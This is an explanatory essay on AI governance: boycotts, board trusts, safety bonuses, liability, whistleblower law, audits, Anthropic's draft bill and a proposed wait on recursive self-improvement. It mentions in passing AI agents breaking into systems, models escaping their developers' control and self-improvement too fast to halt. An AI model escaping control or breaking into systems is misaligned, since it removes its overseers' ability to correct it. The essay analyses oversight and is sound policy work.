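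Large buyers have more influence over suppliers. A government department or a bank that spends $100 million a year on AI could insist that outside experts test each model before delivery, and a supplier would have good reason to agree. But large buyers also put their own interests first. The US government's April 2025 guidance on buying AI covers matters such as protecting agencies' data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. The Pentagon gave its deal to the company that accepted the government's terms.

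### A boycott over extinction warnings

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI the day after Coxon resigned. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger's warning and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Yet Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, because people are too resilient and too widely spread. He fears lesser catastrophes, such as engineered pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, and considers today's systems too unreliable to trust with internet access.

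People who join Marcus's boycott have to give up much more than those who joined QuitGPT. Someone angry about the Pentagon deal could switch to Claude in a few minutes, whereas Marcus wants people to stop using chatbots altogether, at least until companies can make them trustworthy. For some, that would mean paying a human lawyer. He calls the boycott a last resort and would prefer political action.

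### From customer to citizen

People often vote to require things they don't choose to buy. In 2008 about 63% of California's voters approved a measure against keeping hens in cramped cages, although most shoppers were still buying eggs from caged hens. A shopper who chose more expensive eggs affected very few hens, while the law applied to every farm in the state. Some of those voters may not have thought about the price, but others could reasonably have wanted both the cheaper eggs and the law.

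Campaigners against AI increasingly appeal to people as citizens. *Do not accept*, a campaign website, imitates terms of service to list what AI companies have "signed you up for". PauseAI UK, the British branch of a group campaigning to pause frontier AI development, wants large numbers of citizens to pressure politicians. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* compares such campaigns with protests against genetically modified crops and concludes that campaigns aimed directly at AI companies are unlikely to stop development. In Europe, a few alarming events quickly turned public opinion against the crops and led to stricter rules.

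September's warnings may have been an event of this kind. About 50 people a week had been signing up to volunteer for PauseAI. That number doubled after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. This is almost fourteen times the original rate, but tiny compared with the roughly 100 million American adults who, if Quinnipiac is right, are very concerned about human survival.

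Volunteers who fear extinction seldom take drastic action. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to such measures. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, thinks disruptive protest is "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray the movement as criminal. Someone who agrees with him could sincerely expect extinction within ten years and still refuse to block a doorway. The personal risk matters too. In August, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first anti-AI protester to be jailed for direct action.

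### Which motive moved more people

Protesters who fear extinction often march beside people with other complaints. In February, PauseAI and Pull The Plug, a group that emphasises present harms, organised a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that an earlier PauseAI protest drew only a few dozen. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a march on December 5, mentions surveillance, copyright and the environment but not extinction. But one member told the Guardian she had joined because of the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning.

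Objections to data centres can draw more supporters than fear of extinction does. In Scotland, the supporter list of a countryside charity that opposes the centres grew from 400 to 4,000, though joining a list takes less effort than volunteering.

On the available figures, concerns about politics and war have led more customers to act than concerns about extinction have. QuitGPT produced a visible jump in uninstalls, and even a small fraction of its 2.5 million claimed supporters would far outnumber PauseAI's new volunteers. The British poll is the main contrary evidence. Almost a quarter of Britain's adults would be some 13 million people, more than QuitGPT has ever claimed, but the poll figure relies entirely on self-reports.

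Part of the reason may be that people fear humans misusing AI more readily than AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The Pentagon deal was also a specific decision, made on a particular day, that customers could protest by downloading a rival app.

Fear of extinction may count for more in elections, where a voter doesn't have to give anything up alone. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated. But support for a pause was 58% on the left and 44% on the right, and the gap in concern has widened. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely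 to worry about AI ending humanity*.

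## Boards, liability and law

Most worried people want rules that apply to every AI company, and the two-company game helps explain why. In its lower-risk version, each company gets 25 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. If both companies faced a penalty of 30 for racing, both would hold back and get 50 each, instead of the 5 each gets when both race. If only one faced the penalty, it would hold back and get −20 while its rival raced and got 75. The risk of disaster would still fall from 10% to 5%, so a rule that binds only one company can make everybody safer, but that company would have a strong reason to get rid of the rule.

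### Anthropic's trust

A company can try to bind itself by giving some control to people who don't profit from its growth. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and its rules are meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single share, which earns nothing and can't be sold. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but they can choose directors who might.

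That majority is not guaranteed. The board has seven seats, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust fills three by itself and other shareholders fill three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees can therefore count on only three votes, one short of a majority. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

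The seven co-founders also share control of 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the three board seats the trust doesn't influence. A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can control them. On paper, Anthropic's caution depends at least as much on its founders as on its trustees. This arrangement works while the founders are worried about extinction, but if that changed, the trustees could object and might not be able to stop them.

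The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. As far as is known, it has never removed a director or blocked a model, perhaps because it has never needed to. Nobody outside the company can tell how it would behave in a serious dispute.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave new investors little say over any of this. The company warned them in its filing that its mission could lose them money. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered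 more than the price.

The duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce on humanity's behalf. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they need at least $2 million of stock or 2% of the shares, whichever is less. The people who would die in a catastrophe have no such right. Investors who qualify may prefer to sue for more profit.

The listing did make one of Anthropic's claims easier to believe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scornful about the six-week training delay, points out that the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing. A false statement in a filing carries legal risk, so the critic accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

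### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's arrangement gives its non-profit more formal power. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation too. The OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

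Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats Anthropic's public benefit status as more important than OpenAI's foundation. This is hard to reconcile with the formal rules, since OpenAI has the same status and its foundation can appoint the whole board. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation planned to spend its stake, then worth about $130 billion, on causes such as curing diseases. Its directors may not profit personally, but slowing the company down would leave them with less to give away.

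The non-profit's board used its power once, when it removed Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff forced it to reverse the decision within five days. A board's legal power to replace a chief executive may not be enough if the staff refuse to accept the decision. OpenAI announced this year's pauses as company decisions, so it is unclear whether the safety committee had any part in them.

### Bonuses for safety

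A more direct way to make executives care about safety is to tie their pay to it. In 2024, after hackers linked to China and Russia broke into its systems, Microsoft made part of its senior leaders' pay depend on progress in security. It also told all employees that neglecting security could affect their promotions and bonuses. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the breaches, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly because of stock.

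Safety bonuses worked less well at the drilling company Transocean. In 2010 its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people. Transocean still told shareholders that 2010 was its best year ever for safety, based on the frequency and potential severity of its accidents, and paid executives part of their safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families. A measure dominated by common accidents can improve in the same year as a disaster, and companies couldn't base bonuses on extinction itself. A bonus for fewer reported break-ins by AI agents might lead staff to report fewer break-ins rather than prevent them.

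No company that trains frontier models seems to have disclosed a bonus tied to the risk of losing control of AI. Such a bonus would have to be enormous to match the incentive from the founders' shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, worth about $26 billion at the closing price on November 30. A $10 million safety bonus would be worth as much to him as a four-cent rise in the share price, or about 20 cents if he gives away 80% of his wealth, as he has pledged.

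### What a court can collect

Liability for damages should make companies more careful without anyone having to tell them how. If a company must pay for whatever harm it causes, it will prevent any harm that is cheaper to prevent than to pay for. But it can't pay more than it has. Its expected penalty is

p × min(D, A)

where p is the probability of the harm, D is the damage and A is what the company's assets are worth. The table uses invented probabilities and a company with $1 trillion in assets. It values each of eight billion lives at $10 million.

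| Event | Probability | Damage | Expected damage | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in at another company | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| An attack on infrastructure | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Human extinction | 1% | $80,000 trillion | $800 trillion | $0 |

The company has the right incentive to prevent the break-in, but only a fifth of the incentive it should have to prevent the attack. For extinction, the formula would give $10 billion, but the company would pay no damages because nobody would be alive to sue.

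In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging for such dangers in advance. Some AI accidents that a court can compensate may reveal that the company also risked something far worse. In those cases, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to account for the catastrophe that could have happened. In simplified form, the added damages would be

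(p × D) / q

where q is the probability that such an accident happens and leads to a judgment. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which is an expected loss of $80 billion, and a 10% chance of a revealing accident. The court would then award $800 billion. Since the company has a one-in-ten chance of paying it, its expected penalty equals the expected loss.

However, the company's assets still limit the damages it can pay. With $1 trillion in assets and the same 10% chance of an accident, it can be charged in full only for an extinction risk of up to about 1.25 in a million. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk from AI as a whole at more than 10% within a decade. A company that contributed even a small share of that could pay only a tiny fraction of the correct damages. Still, a 10% chance of bankruptcy should worry most executives. Weil also suggests compulsory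 insurance, which would increase the amount a court could collect and give insurers a reason to demand precautions.

American courts may not allow awards of this size. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a break-in did $100 million of damage, that would limit them to less than $1 billion, far below the $800 billion in the example. In 1993, however, the Court had upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the potential loss was much greater. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to persuade judges or legislators to drop that condition.

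A jury would also have to estimate the probability of extinction, and AI researchers' estimates differ enormously. And the proposal gives companies a reason to hide near misses. The proposal works best if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent extinction, which may be true of better monitoring but not of a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people.

Amodei wants a milder rule. In the November essay that thezvi quotes, he says AI companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they obeyed AI regulations. Under that rule, a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the danger that remains. Weil would make developers pay for some kinds of harm even when they were careful, so that they would also have to consider whether to train the model at all. Amodei and thezvi both think liability isn't enough without regulation,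 and the table supports their view.

### Suing before the harm

A court can also order a company to stop doing something, which avoids the problem of collecting damages after a disaster. Eight American states have asked for such orders against OpenAI. Their suits are mostly about harm to children and misleading claims of safety, but the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until safeguards are in place.

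These suits rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law, which legislators didn't design to address extinction. A judge might grant the child-safety demands and ignore the rest. Even a complete victory would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could continue the same research until somebody sued them too.

### Protecting people who report a danger

Courts and regulators can only act on what they know, and they often depend on company staff to tell them. In the 2024 letter published by Quartz, current and former AI company employees explained that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers in AI development are legal. OpenAI also used to make departing staff choose between criticising the company and keeping their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to promise silence even though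 he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

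But SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks. Jacob Coxon's work on pretraining might not have qualified. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. Contact with outside researchers led to the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect workers, including contractors, who report a failure to respond to a serious danger, even if the failure was legal. Someone who lost their job for such a report could get it back and receive double their lost pay. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

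The European Union's general whistleblower rules cover breaches of its AI Act. They protect employees, contractors and job applicants, and allow them to go to the press if the danger is imminent or the authorities fail to act. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and the rules may not help an engineer in San Francisco much.

All three sets of rules apply to every company within their reach, so they don't put a careful developer at a disadvantage. They could also help companies trust one another, because a developer that secretly broke a shared limit would have to worry that its own staff would report it. But the reports mostly go to officials in confidence, so a rival deciding whether to race may never hear of them.

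### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

State laws have begun to give officials more information about AI companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic endorsed the bill because companies might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has passed SB 315, which adds outside audits. Such audits don't depend on an employee being brave enough to speak up.

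The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI's average stock award per employee in 2025. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A company could easily afford to ignore these laws, though it might care more about its reputation and about how a jury would view the violation.

The White House accord, signed in September by Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, covers most of the important American companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but is voluntary. Each company can therefore make the same promise as its rivals without knowing whether they will keep it.

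An audit also loses much of its value if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit on soot and dust, when 59% actually did. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories reduced their pollution.

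AI is harder to audit than soot emissions because no instrument measures extinction risk. Companies can also prepare material for the auditor. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own use.

Evaluators who work inside a company are harder to mislead than auditors who read its reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting them to check, at the level of "nuts and bolts", whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. In June, Anthropic had also made a proposal close to what worked in Gujarat. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would stop companies from picking the most lenient.

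OpenAI's federal proposal has a similar gap between its aims and its details. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds that the proposal explains how federal rules would override state laws (preemption) much more fully than it explains who would assess the models and how.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published the draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators. But developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who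 otherwise called the draft fairly reasonable, warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Most of the anger concerned the power to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, several things would have to happen before a halt.

1. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.
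2. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. The commerce secretary would have to show that no milder measure would work.
4. A federal court in Washington would have to agree, without deferring to the secretary's judgement.

The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of extinction next year would clearly qualify, because the danger might not count as "present or impending". Recursive self-improvement is especially hard to address under such a test, because by the time the government could prove that the danger was imminent, the process might be too fast to stop.

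thezvi objects that the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't have met the threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) confirms that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. This is a fair complaint about incident reports that depend on actual harm, but a halt would require only the risk of such harm, so a court wouldn't have to wait for fifty deaths.

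In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes a reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage threshold came from California law and that the company would reconsider it. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model the developer was using only internally. thezvi calls this a big improvement on earlier rules, but he thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

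Anthropic had reason to fear that arrangement. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. LawAI, where Bullock works, published a commentary criticising the lack of due process in an improvised federal action against a model and calling for legislation instead. A company can believe that somebody should be able to stop dangerous AI and still distrust the officials who would do it. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court as well, so that one hostile or passive official couldn't decide everything.

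Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, attacked the draft from the other side, saying it could cover much of Silicon Valley, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). By November 30 Amodei was asking for more than the draft had offered. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that the government should block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

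### A compulsory wait

Under Amodei's proposal, every new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could be used to help improve its successors, so the government wouldn't have to show that a particular model was dangerous. Even the 60-day wait would be longer than a halt under Anthropic's October draft.

The rule would have the most effect when recursive self-improvement was fastest. Suppose each model could design and train its successor in a day, and older models were too weak to help. A company could then get through 365 generations in a year with no wait, 24 with a 14-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. If people still needed eight months to build each model, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most three eighths, and by less if the older model was nearly as useful. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which the company may lengthen over time, according to The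 Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A wait would also make finishing first less valuable, because a company couldn't immediately use its lead to gain a larger one. But the wait might be hard to enforce. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides which work counts as safety. A company could also start using a partly trained model and delay declaring it finished. Inspectors would have to monitor what the model was doing every day, which is another reason to place evaluators inside the companies.

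### Which rules bind rivals

| Arrangement | Companies it covers | What happens if a rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, foundation or safety bonus | One | Nothing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One | Nothing |
| White House accord | Six signatories | No legal penalty |
| State safety laws | Large developers operating in the state | Fines of up to a few million dollars |
| Liability | Any company a court can reach | It pays after causing harm, up to the value of its assets |
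| Proposed 60-to-90-day wait | Frontier developers under American law | Depends on the penalty Congress chooses |

None of these arrangements binds a Chinese developer that doesn't operate in the United States or Europe. A 90-day wait for each new model could also reduce America's lead by more than Anthropic's single six-week delay, unless that lead were protected by the export controls Amodei wants.

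In the United States, only Congress can bind every leading company to the same pace. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

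The November elections strengthened supporters of tougher rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which seems possible for a bill on audits and incident reports. But President Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If everybody voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
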